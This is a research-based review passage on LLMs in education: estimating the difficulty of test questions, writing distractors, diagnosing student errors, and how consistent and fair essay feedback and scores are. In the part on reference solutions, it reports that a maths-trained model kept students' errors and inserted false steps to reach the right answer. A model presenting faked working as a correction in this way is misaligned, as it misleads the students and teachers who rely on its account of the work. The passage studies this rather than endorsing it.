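Studies with a wider range of difficulty found a moderate relationship between LLMs' difficulty ratings and actual difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 LLMs to rate existing test questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results. On mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, the average correlation was 0.41. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-4o but only 0.25 for GPT-5, which is much better at mathematics, probably because a model that solves every question easily has little basis for estimating where a sixteen-year-old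 will get stuck. The advanced models tended to overestimate students' ability.

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. GPT-4.1 did best among the LLMs, with an agreement of 0.58, where 0 is chance. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were and was very poor at recognising the hard ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a finding of the same bias in ten LLMs on a Brazilian national test.

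LLMs underestimated the difficulty of questions that professionals had written, but the error was the opposite in the classroom studies. The questions that LLMs wrote for Isley and colleagues were easier than the prompt requested. A teacher therefore can't fix the problem by always asking for one level higher.

Some results are more encouraging. In the Portuguese study, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of its own questions, and pupils got 31% wrong in the half it rated harder, compared with 13% in the other half. Those ratings were useful, although the result comes from only 33 questions. The models' ratings also agreed better with pupils' results when they rated a finished question than when they chose a rating while writing it. This suggests asking for the difficulty in a separate message.

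Simulating a class predicts a question's difficulty better than asking a model to rate it. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had LLMs answer mathematics questions as students at four skill levels, and estimated difficulty from the share of simulated students who answered correctly. The estimates' correlations with real results were as high as 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Models that were weaker at mathematics generally gave better estimates. The method needs between 4 and 48 hours on a specialised processor, so it suits publishers better than individual teachers. Li and colleagues used a much simpler method, averaging a model's ratings from several prompts, including ones that described a weak, an average and a strong student. This raised GPT-4o's correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.55 to 0.65.

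A question's discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger from weaker candidates, is harder to predict than its difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 LLMs to predict the discrimination of 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, with the answers provided. They tried four prompts with each model and compared questions only with others at the same level of English. The median correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.012. The highest, from GPT-5.5, was 0.172, which may be partly luck because it was the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt.

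The researchers got better predictions by having the LLMs take the test and treating them as a group of candidates. A question then counted as discriminating if the models that did well on the rest of the test tended to get it right. This raised the correlation to 0.231. If a test developer used this method to choose a fifth of the questions for human review, it would catch about 41% of those that separated real candidates poorly. Telling a model to act as a weaker candidate barely changed its answers, with an average gap of about half a percentage point between the "high" and "low" prompts.

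The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" are rough guesses that a teacher needs to check against her own class. She can control the difficulty better by describing what each level should involve. For adding fractions, easy questions could use equal denominators, medium ones a denominator that is a multiple of the other, and hard ones denominators with no common factor and answers above 1. The LLM can follow these instructions, and the teacher can quickly check whether it did.

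A teacher can use students' answers to check whether the levels were right. In a class of thirty, a question that 27 students get right is almost certainly easier for them than one that 15 get right, while a difference between 18 and 21 could easily be chance. She can also roughly check discrimination by comparing the eight strongest students with the eight weakest, which is close to the 27% that the Portuguese researchers used. If seven of the strongest and three of the weakest answer correctly, the question probably separates stronger students from weaker ones. If the weakest do better than the strongest, the wording and the answer key are worth rechecking.

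### Wrong options that students choose

A good distractor in mathematics is the answer a student would reach by making a particular mistake. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, give the example of 1/3 ÷ 1/2. The usual method is to turn the second fraction over and multiply:

1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3 × 2/1 = 2/3

A student solving 1/3 ÷ 1/2 who forgets to turn the second fraction over gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so 1/6 is a good distractor. Turning over the first fraction instead gives 3/1 × 1/2 = 3/2, and turning over both gives 3/1 × 2/1 = 6. With these three distractors, a wrong answer suggests which step to reteach. A teacher would learn very little from a distractor such as −2/3, which only changes the sign of the right answer.

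A sound question can also fail to reveal a mistake because of the numbers it uses. In 1/2 ÷ 1/2, a student who turns over the wrong fraction still gets the correct answer, since 2/1 × 1/2 = 1.

LLMs can write distractors by working through the mistakes students might make. Zengaffinen and colleagues gave two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, 429 school mathematics questions for which experts had already written distractors. When the models reasoned before answering, they usually solved the problem, described possible misunderstandings, worked through the resulting mistakes and then picked three answers. Their choices included about 52% of the experts' distractors. Without reasoning, DeepSeek matched 34% and GLM 42%, and DeepSeek offered the correct answer as a distractor about four times in every ten questions. Most failures came from solving the problem wrongly or choosing poorly among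 the candidates. Supplying the correct answer, which takes a teacher almost no effort, improved the match with the experts by 8%.

Matching the experts is an indirect test, since experts can also misjudge which wrong answers will tempt students. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *Brains vs. Algorithms?* (2026), 80 high-school students took an online course that combined algebra with lessons on AI. Five of its questions included distractors from both the course developers and GPT-4o. The human-written distractors generally drew more students on the first attempt. Excluding one question that allowed several answers, only one distractor written by GPT-4o alone attracted more than 10% of students. GPT-4o and the developers had both produced the most popular distractor, which 71.8% of students chose.

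Four experts also picked the best distractors without knowing their source. In one question, students had to identify what the variable C_best stood for in a program that classified reviews as positive or not. The answer was the number of times the word "best" appeared. The experts' favourite distractor, written by GPT-4o, was "the overall sentiment score of the review". They considered this a common misunderstanding, but no student chose it on the first attempt.

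A distractor should mainly attract students who lack the knowledge that the question tests, so popularity alone doesn't make it good. In another of the five questions, students had to select the phrases that the program could find in a review, and 60% chose the developers' distractor "top notch". It was wrong because the review spelled it "top-notch" and the program needed an exact match. Some of those students may have understood exact matching but missed the hyphen. Liu and colleagues did not report whether weaker students were more likely to choose any of these distractors.

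The Portuguese results also lean towards human writers. Pupils chose each of the three distractors at least once in 19 of the 33 human-written questions, compared with 17 of the 33 from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and 15 of the 33 from GPT-4o. Differences this small are weak evidence. All these comparisons used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Asking a second chatbot for alternatives may not add much, however, because *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different LLMs wrote similar distractors, which were generally unlike those written by people.

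LLMs are also unreliable at predicting which distractors will attract students. The simulated students in *Take Out Your Calculators* predicted difficulty well, but their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions. With three distractors, guessing would match about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.315) between how often LLMs and real candidates chose each distractor. The correlation was only 0.086 for how strongly each distractor attracted weaker candidates in particular.

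Students' own mistakes are a better source of distractors. A teacher can set 1/2 + 1/3 without options and note the wrong answers. If several children write 2/5, they have probably added the tops and the bottoms separately, and she can use 2/5 as a distractor in next year's multiple-choice version. For a topic she has never taught, she can ask the LLM for six or seven possible distractors, each with the mistake that leads to it, and keep those she recognises from marking similar work.

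## Whether AI feedback correctly identifies what is wrong in a student's work

To comment usefully on a student's work, a teacher or an LLM has to read it, find the error, infer what caused it and choose what to say. Any of these steps can fail when the others succeed. Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 4) = 21 and writes:

3x + 4 = 21

3x = 17

x = 17/3

A student solving 3(x + 4) = 21 multiplies the x by 3 but not the 4, and gets 17/3 instead of 3. Everything after her first line is correct. An LLM working from a photograph might misread the question, miss the brackets and mark 17/3 as right, since it does solve 3x + 4 = 21. The comment "check your subtraction" would be right that there is a mistake but wrong about the cause, and the student will take 4 from 21 and get 17 again. The comment "x = 3" is correct, but she can copy the answer without finding out what she did wrong. "What does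 the 3 multiply?" points to the cause and leaves her to correct the mistake herself.

The same thing happens in English. Suppose a student writes that Macbeth feels no guilt after killing Duncan, and quotes "Will all great Neptune's ocean wash this blood clean from my hand?" as evidence. The quotation suggests the opposite. The student's paragraph also has two misplaced commas. If the LLM corrects only the commas, its feedback is accurate but misses the main problem. The comment "Find a better quotation" addresses the mismatch, but wrongly implies that the student should change the quotation rather than the claim. The question "Why does he think the sea can't wash his hand clean?" directs the student back to the line and lets her work out that her claim is wrong.

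An accuracy figure for AI feedback therefore means little until it is clear which step the researchers tested.

### Reading handwriting and diagrams

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 600 photographed solutions to five questions from two university courses. The course instructors wrote a rubric for each question and marked all the solutions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with them on 95% of rubric items, but only 89% on one question. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 did somewhat worse.

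About 87% of Gemini's disagreements with the instructors came from misreading the student's work, usually because the photograph was blurred or rotated. Sometimes the model filled the gaps with text that resembled the reference solution but wasn't in the student's work. In one case, it produced a correct answer from a sideways photograph. This may be why it wrongly ticked rubric items 2.5 times as often as it missed ones that the instructors had ticked.

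Small misreadings of a student's mathematics can lead to wrong feedback. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of handwritten university work in science and engineering, lists misreadings that include dropped minus signs, omitted steps and wrongly connected wires in circuit diagrams. In one example, (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/16) was read as 8/(8 + 16), which changed its value from 2/3 to 1/3. Any comment based on that reading would be about a mistake the student didn't make.

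Models also read incorrect student work less accurately than correct work. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025 with questions about 2,030 images of school students' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to mathematics problems. Most of the questions were only about what was on the page, such as how many triangles the student had drawn. On the same problem, every model was 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate when describing correct work than work with a mistake. Untidy writing does not explain this gap, because after one of the researchers neatly redrew 336 of the answers, the four models they retested still did worse on those with mistakes.

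A more likely explanation is that the models partly describe the solution they expect. One student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model's answer was 9, the number in a correct solution. When the four models wrongly described mistaken work, 29% to 35% of their answers matched what most of the students who answered correctly had done. Models are therefore most likely to misread the work of the students who most need a comment. Before using a comment on a photographed answer, a teacher can ask the LLM to type out the student's working and check it against the photo.

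### Finding the error

Typing in a student's work means the model doesn't have to read an image, but it can still misjudge the student's errors. When Lucy and colleagues gave models a teacher's written description of each image, the models answered questions about the student's errors better, but still not as well as they answered other kinds of question from the images alone. On yes-or-no questions about correctness, some scored close to chance. Some models reported errors that weren't there, and others missed real ones.

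Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models could locate the first wrong step in typed solutions. They used 1,002 wrong attempts at school word problems, in which people had already marked the first error. GPT-4o found the right step 54% of the time, and 39% of the time on a set of harder problems. A model's ability to solve a problem had little bearing on whether it found the student's mistake.

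The step that the models identified as the source of an error depended partly on the type of mistake. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step after the one where the student first went wrong, probably because a misreading only becomes obvious once it produces a strange number. When a student had left out or added a quantity, the models tended to point slightly too early. When they misplaced a calculation error, they did not consistently point too early or too late.

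These were 2024 models, and newer ones are probably better. The most alarming figures come from even older models. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints were too poor to use, but few teachers would now use that version.

Even an old model can do much better when it is given the correct answers. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used the lecturers' solutions to comment on their answers. The researcher who marks the real exam read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. About 7% contained an error, counting anything that might mislead a student in a first statistics course. At that rate, a teacher who asked for one comment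 on each of thirty answers would get about two faulty comments.

### Correct work marked as wrong

Another student might solve 3(x + 4) = 21 by dividing both sides by 3, which gives x + 4 = 7 and then x = 3. This is quicker than multiplying out the bracket. But if the teacher multiplied out first, an LLM that compares the two solutions line by line may report a missing step.

*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a physics feedback system that ties its comments on each problem to one worked-out solution. Students generally found the comments useful and correct, but some complained that the system did not adapt when they used another valid method. The researchers acknowledge that their design pushes students towards a single method and can flag good alternatives as mistakes. They suggest first checking whether the student has followed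 the expected solution and, if not, letting the LLM reason without that solution, although the LLM would then make more errors.

Models can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in an unusual form. Levine and colleagues found that models occasionally rejected rounded decimals when the reference answer was an exact fraction, because they made mistakes converting between the two. On one question, the rubric accepted either a vector or the same vector with all signs reversed. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise the reversed version, and most of its disagreements with the instructors on that question were mistakes in applying the rubric.

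Small models can mark many correct answers as wrong. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 2,262 tutoring exchanges, which included both correct and incorrect student answers. When the models saw only the student's last message, they recognised 44% of the correct answers as correct. With the whole conversation, they recognised only 20%, because the extra context made them more likely to answer "incorrect".

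The same extra context seemed to improve the models on two other collections of exchanges, but those collections contained only wrong answers, so a model could do well by finding fault with everything. A teacher who tests a chatbot only on a few mistakes from her class could be misled in the same way. Including some correct answers, preferably ones that use an unusual method, would help her avoid this.

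### Inferring the cause

The student who wrote 3x + 4 may think that a number outside a bracket multiplies only the first term inside it, or she may know the rule and have been in a hurry. Her working looks the same in both cases. She needs only a reminder if she was in a hurry, but if she misunderstands the rule, she needs to look at the idea again, perhaps with a drawing of three identical groups.

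*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models could make this kind of distinction. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were asked to use transcripts of online mathematics tutoring to choose the cause of a student's error at each of 100 moments. The options were uncertainty, using numbers from another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, and a procedural slip (the right method carried out wrongly). The models could also answer that the transcript did not contain enough information. They received detailed definitions and 17 worked examples, far more guidance than a teacher would normally type.

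Two researchers labelled the same moments and settled their disagreements by going back to the transcripts. The models' agreement with the settled labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. A stronger Gemini model with the maximum time to reason made no difference.

The models diagnosed conceptual gaps too often. For the six errors that the researchers attributed to a slip, the models chose "slip" only 22% of the time and "conceptual gap" 61% of the time. Six is a small sample, but "conceptual gap" was also the most common wrong label for every other category. The researchers judged that 21 of the 100 transcripts contained too little information for a diagnosis, while each model labelled only 9 or 10 that way. In one of the 21, the recording became unclear halfway through a student's division, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

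A model with this tendency would probably explain brackets from the beginning to a student who had only rushed, which would waste her time. One tutor interviewed by Cohn and colleagues feared that students often corrected this way would decide they were bad at mathematics.

People find the task hard too. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 moments, and their agreement (0.59) was about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels. But the researchers could settle their disagreements by looking at the evidence again, whereas the models tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Agreement between models was 0.76 to 0.78, and a majority vote among the three matched the researchers' labels no better than the best single model did. A teacher who doubts a diagnosis and asks a second chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer.

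Looking at more of the student's work can help the teacher identify the cause. If the student also expands 5(x + 2) as 5x + 2 when solving 5(x + 2) = 30, a rushed slip becomes less likely. The teacher can also choose a comment that suits either cause, such as "Put your answer back into the original equation." Substituting 17/3 into 3(x + 4) = 21 gives 29 instead of 21, which shows the student that something is wrong without assuming why.

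Finding an error and diagnosing it also seem to be separate abilities. Of the five small models that Lee and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B was the best at judging whether a student's latest message in the mixed collection was right or wrong, but the worst at picking the student's misconception from a list of 55. It got at most 26% right, while Qwen3.5-9B, the best on this task, got 55%. All five models were better at identifying faulty procedures than faulty concepts.

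### Comments on writing

Essays usually have no single correct answer, so researchers mostly ask people to rate the comments. In the best-known early comparison, Steiss and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and 16 experienced educators comment on 200 essays from students in grades 6 to 12 (ages 11 to 18). *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the educators' comments scored higher for accuracy, clear directions, choice of priorities and supportive tone, while GPT-3.5's were more closely tied to the marking criteria. The differences were modest. This was a demanding test for GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, because most of the educators had taught writing for over 15 years and all had just had three hours of training in feedback.

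The educators did better at setting priorities, which fits the comma problem in the *Macbeth* paragraph. Lu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that LLMs tend to focus on grammar and syntax where experts address the ideas, particularly when the model has no explicit rubric. A reader can see a wrong comma by looking at one sentence, but has to understand and compare a quotation and a claim to see that they contradict each other.

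Chen and colleagues' own study, from August 2026, gives a more favourable picture of a newer model, although OpenAI's o1 is itself from 2024. Students in an introductory programming course had described in plain English what short pieces of code did. Nine teaching assistants and o1 wrote comments on 90 of these answers, with sample correct answers in front of them. Three of the researchers then scored every comment from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, without knowing who had written it:

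- It acknowledges what the student got right.
- It identifies at least one important flaw, if there is one.
- It gives guidance that the student can act on.
- It does not reveal the answer.
- It addresses the student in a natural, conversational way.

The model averaged 8.5 out of 10. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two were higher than the model's. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

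The criteria separate some of the same steps as the bracket example. One student described code that finds the mean of a list as computing "the average of the function". An assistant replied that it was the average of the function's parameter, not of the function itself. The raters gave this reply full marks for identifying the flaw and for guidance but none for concealing the answer, because it supplied the exact words that were missing, which is equivalent to writing "x = 3".

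A comment could get full marks for identifying one important flaw, so a high score does not mean that it found everything wrong with an answer. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a comment had identified the flaw. When o1 scored the comments, it rated its own higher than the researchers had and the assistants' lower, so studies that use an LLM as the only judge call for some caution.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, by Agostini and Picasso (2026), compared the comments of seven models from 2024 on 35 lesson designs by groups of trainee secondary teachers in Italy. GPT-4o counted how many of each model's 35 sets of comments contained praise, various kinds of criticism, advice and questions. Every model praised every lesson design, but the number of designs whose content they criticised ranged from 5 for Mixtral and 8 for GPT-4o to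 30 each for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Qwen2.

These counts show which models tended to criticise, but nobody checked whether the criticism was right. Some of the counting also looks doubtful, because one example of advice for the students' future learning reads "Evaluators could provide more guidance for long-term improvement", which isn't addressed to students. The study supports the claim that praise from an LLM carries little information more strongly than the claim that any of the seven models can tell a weak lesson from a strong one.

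Neither of the 2026 studies used school essays. Describing four lines of code is more like answering a short-answer question than arguing about guilt in *Macbeth*, and o1 had sample answers to compare with. Current models may well notice that the Neptune quotation contradicts the claim, but these results don't show how often they would.

### What makes the comments more accurate

Giving the model a reference solution helps it find errors. Srivatsa and colleagues tested their models with and without one. They also tried having the model first correct the student's work, using the reference solution but keeping the student's method, and then compare the corrected version with the original to find the error. For some of the models, the table gives the share of school problems on which each found the first wrong step. Random guessing would score 18%.

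| Model | No solution | Reference solution | Solution in the student's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45% | 30% | 19% |

A model given a reference solution can compare the student's work with it instead of working everything out itself. The bracket example shows why the solution should use the student's own method. If it goes from 3(x + 4) = 21 to x + 4 = 7, none of its lines resembles the student's until the final answer. A solution that expands the bracket, as she did, goes 3x + 12 = 21, 3x = 9, x = 3. She wrote 3x + 4 = 21, 3x = 17, x = 17/3, so the comparison shows the error in her first line, where she has 4 instead of 12.

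The exception in the table is a model trained specifically to solve mathematics problems. When it corrected students' work, it often left the original error and added false steps later to reach the right final answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given the problem without the student's work. Teachers who ask for a corrected version should therefore check the working as well as the final answer.

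In English, a rubric can partly take the place of a reference solution. The prompt "Comment on this paragraph" doesn't specify what matters, so the LLM may comment on something easy, such as commas. "Does the quotation support the claim?" directs it to the two parts that conflict. Lu and colleagues built a system that applies this approach to economics essays. For each rubric item, it finds the relevant sentences, judges whether they meet the item and only then drafts a comment. They credit much of the system's reliability to detailed rubrics that the instructors had refined over several rounds, but their experiment compared comments written with and without the system, so it doesn't isolate the rubrics' contribution.

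Rubric items work better when each covers one requirement. Levine and colleagues found that models sometimes ticked a complicated item when the student had done only part of what it required. An item such as "chooses a relevant quotation and explains how it supports the claim" is prone to this mistake, and a teacher can easily split it in two.

A teacher can also mark the answer right or wrong herself before asking for a comment. For 17/3, this is quick and should prevent the worst outcome, a comment that congratulates the student on a wrong answer. Srivatsa and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback became more reliable when the system checked the student's solution before writing a hint, and a teacher's verdict is usually a better check. But knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't explain why the student got it wrong. All the moments in Cohn and colleagues' study came from tasks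 that the student had not completed successfully, and the models often misjudged the reason.

Lee and colleagues found that small models made little use of information about the cause of a student's error. They had LLMs tutor simulated students, each with a known misconception, and then tested the simulated students on a new problem. The results were almost the same whether the tutor was told the actual misconception or a wrong one. Real students might have responded differently to the two kinds of tutoring, and larger models may use such information better. Still, a teacher who types "she only multiplied the first term" should check that the AI's comment addresses that error.

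The prompt can also specify what to leave out. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI teaching assistant meant to focus on the most fundamental conceptual problem, even when it had found several real errors, and to flag when it could not determine whether a solution was correct. The models in Cohn and colleagues' study almost always gave a diagnosis, so a teacher probably has to ask explicitly for such uncertainty to be flagged.

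### Whether wrong feedback harms learning

Wrong feedback can harm learning, and the harm seems to depend on which kind of mistake the grader makes. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), Li, Hsu and colleagues ran an experiment in which, according to Orgill (2026), they deliberately had an automatic grader mark some wrong answers as right and some right answers as wrong. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake. A student who is told that her correct answer is wrong has a reason to check it, but if she is told that 17/3 is correct, she will probably move on and leave out the bracket in the next question too. This makes it more worrying that Gemini 3 Flash tended to give unearned credit when it misread handwriting.

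Wrong feedback on correct work can also do harm. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant who solved a game theory problem correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after an LLM made a wrong suggestion. Looking things up may not protect students from such errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues found that most people learning a science or technology topic online struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even with reading materials and the internet available.

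Students' opinions of feedback are a poor guide to how much its errors harm their learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of faulty feedback in a mathematics tutoring system. Students found the feedback less useful the more errors it contained, but their learning gains did not follow the same pattern. Students can therefore dislike comments that do them little harm, and they are unlikely to complain about a comment that wrongly approves their work. If a teacher has time to check only some comments before passing them on, the ones that tell students they are right are probably the best place to start.

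## Whether similar work gets similar feedback

An accurate comment on one draft can still be unfair if other students made the same mistake and weren't told. For example, if two students quote the Neptune line even though it contradicts their claims, and the LLM points this out to only one of them, the other will probably correct her punctuation and leave the contradiction in place.

Reliability here means both consistency, where the same work submitted twice gets the same judgement, and fairness, where work of equal quality gets equal treatment whoever wrote it. An LLM can have one without the other. If it always judged girls' work more leniently, it would be consistent but unfair. If it chose its comments at random, it would treat girls and boys alike, but no student could rely on its feedback.

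Most of the research measures scores, because they are easier to compare than comments. Scores matter for formative feedback because they are evidence of the judgement behind a comment. An LLM that judges an excellent essay to be average will probably give the student the wrong advice, even if the teacher never asks for a score.

### Why the same draft can get different comments

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, and each word affects the ones after it, so chance can change what a whole comment is about. A comment on a *Macbeth* paragraph that happens to begin "Your quotation" will go on to discuss the evidence, while one that begins "Your opening sentence" may never mention it. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested LLMs as essay markers, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between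 repeated runs to this setting, depending on the model. Setting it to zero made the scores steadier but hardly changed how harsh or lenient each model was. Teachers usually can't see this setting in a chatbot.

The wording of the prompt also matters, and its effects are hard to predict. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, found that changes in wording affected essay scores differently across models, so a phrase that helps with one chatbot may not help with another. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, cite earlier research in which the order of answers affected how LLMs judged them.

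Earlier messages in the same chat can also shift a judgement. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) tested 11 models on identical items, presented either alone or after a long run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. The models' verdicts shifted towards the earlier ones. The average shift was small (0.17 SD in the revised version), and the items were not school essays. Still, a teacher who pastes thirty drafts into one chat might get a slightly harsher comment on the eleventh if the first ten were weak. Starting a new chat with the same prompt for each draft removes this problem but takes a few more clicks.

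### Consistent scores that are wrong

Repeated runs agree closely on average but less closely for individual students. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model graded 435 handwritten exams four times. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between students, was 0.99. But between any two runs, a student's total out of 40 was identical only 67.5% of the time and differed by more than one mark about 23% of the time. The correlation was still high because totals varied far more between students (by roughly 8 or 9 marks, as these figures imply) than between runs for the same student.

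An exam total also averages out some of the variation in scores for individual answers, whereas a comment usually depends on a single answer. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) tested three models on short answers. The most consistent, DeepSeek, also had an intraclass correlation of 0.99, but that was for the average of several runs. Any two of its runs gave an answer the same score only 72% of the time. DeepSeek was also less accurate than a GPT model, whose scores correlated better with the official marks.

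A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as this invented example shows. Four students each write a paragraph on *Macbeth*, and trained markers agree on a score out of 6 for each one. An LLM scores the paragraphs on Monday and again on Tuesday.

| Paragraph | Markers' score | LLM on Monday | LLM on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 4 |

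The two runs agree completely, but the LLM can't tell the best paragraph from a fairly good one. *LLM Judges as Raters* states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate," so running the LLM ten more times would not help.

Researchers usually measure agreement on essay scores with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It squares each difference between two markers' scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and compares the total with what chance would produce. In the example, the squared differences between the markers and the LLM are 1, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 5. Pairing the same two sets of scores at random would give an average total of 16. So

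QWK = 1 − 5/16 ≈ 0.69.

On this scale, 1 is again perfect agreement, and the usual minimum for scoring essays automatically is 0.70. This LLM would narrowly miss that minimum, even though its score for the best paragraph was two points off.

Rangel and Davalos used QWK to compare 22 recent models on argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 10. They gave each model the official scoring guide but no sample essays. Human markers of essays from this collection agree with one another at a QWK of 0.745. The 18 open models (those anyone can download and run) agreed with the human scores at between 0.27 and 0.60 on 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, which is about the level of agreement between human markers. However, the researchers tested these two on only 50 essays, and the plausible range for Fable is 0.59 to 0.85.

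Switching between open models probably changes the judgement more than asking the same model twice. The typical agreement between two open models was only 0.53. A newer version was not always closer to the human markers. GLM-5.3 scored 0.50, while GLM-5.2 scored 0.60. So two students in parallel classes could get different judgements on similar work because their teachers use different chatbots, and a student's feedback could change mid-year because the company updated its model.

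### Essays pulled towards the middle

The mistake on paragraph D is typical. All 18 open models in Rangel and Davalos's study bunched their scores in the middle of the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human markers gave those scores to 85%. The models' average score was 4.0 for essays that human markers had given a 6, and 2.15 for essays they had given a 1. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) found a "bias towards the middle" in GPT-4's essay grades, so two years of new models have not removed it.

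A model's average score can hide this problem. Kimi-K2.6's average almost exactly matched the human markers' because it scored weak essays higher than they did and strong essays lower, and the differences cancelled out. The median score of the best three models agreed with the human markers no better than the best single model's score did, because the models shared this pattern.

The models also gave less weight to length than people did. Compared with human markers, they scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher and the longest fifth about three quarters of a point lower. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, likewise found that LLMs scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human markers did. The LLMs are not necessarily always at fault, because although a longer essay often develops its argument further, people may also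 reward length for its own sake. In Rangel and Davalos's data, a formula that used only word count, fitted to 100 human-scored essays, matched the human scores better than any of the open models did.

Rangel and Davalos measured only scores, but if comments follow the same pattern, the weakest and strongest students would get the least useful feedback. A weak essay would get reassurance when it needs a new plan, and an excellent one would get routine advice that its author has already followed. Rangel and Davalos cite research in which adding sample essays to the prompt brought LLMs' scores substantially closer to people's, while more detailed scoring guides often did not. A teacher could try this by pasting in a weak, a middling and a strong paragraph from last year, with the comments she gave each.

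### Telling the model who the student is

A simple way to test fairness is to keep the essay the same, change what the model is told about its author, and compare the comments. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) did this in *Marked Pedagogies* with 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders (aged about 13). Half were arguments for or against compulsory community service, and half were arguments that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. The basic prompt was to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. Other versions added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White."

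When the prompt described the student as Black rather than White, words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" became more common in the comments, and words such as "evidence", "claim", "unclear" and "should" became rarer. Tan and colleagues interpret this as more praise and less substantive criticism. For students described as Hispanic or as learning English, the comments concentrated on grammar and correct English. One comment for a student described as Asian included the advice to capitalize "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail." Comments for girls were warmer ("I love your confidence"), while those for boys contained more requests for evidence.

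Labels about ability and motivation had similar effects, even though the essays were identical. The models mostly corrected the spelling of students described as low achievers and invited high achievers to expand their arguments. If the prompt mentioned a learning disability, the models suggested shorter and simpler sentences.

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 most distinctive words for each label. Words from the list for Black students made up about 1.0% of the comments when the prompt did not describe the student, 1.4% when it described the student as White and 2.9% when it described the student as Black. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words whose use differed between these same sets of comments. The figures count words, so they don't show how many useful criticisms each group missed.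 According to The Hechinger Report, the differences might be hard to notice in a single piece of feedback but were clear across hundreds of essays.

The four models in the study, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, are old by now. Newer models may behave differently, but greater ability doesn't seem to guarantee fairness. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM tutors, including GPT-5-mini, teach mathematics and science to a simulated student. The smallest model treated the groups most alike, while the four more capable ones all had wide gaps between groups. Information about first language and immigration changed the tutoring more than information about gender or family income did.

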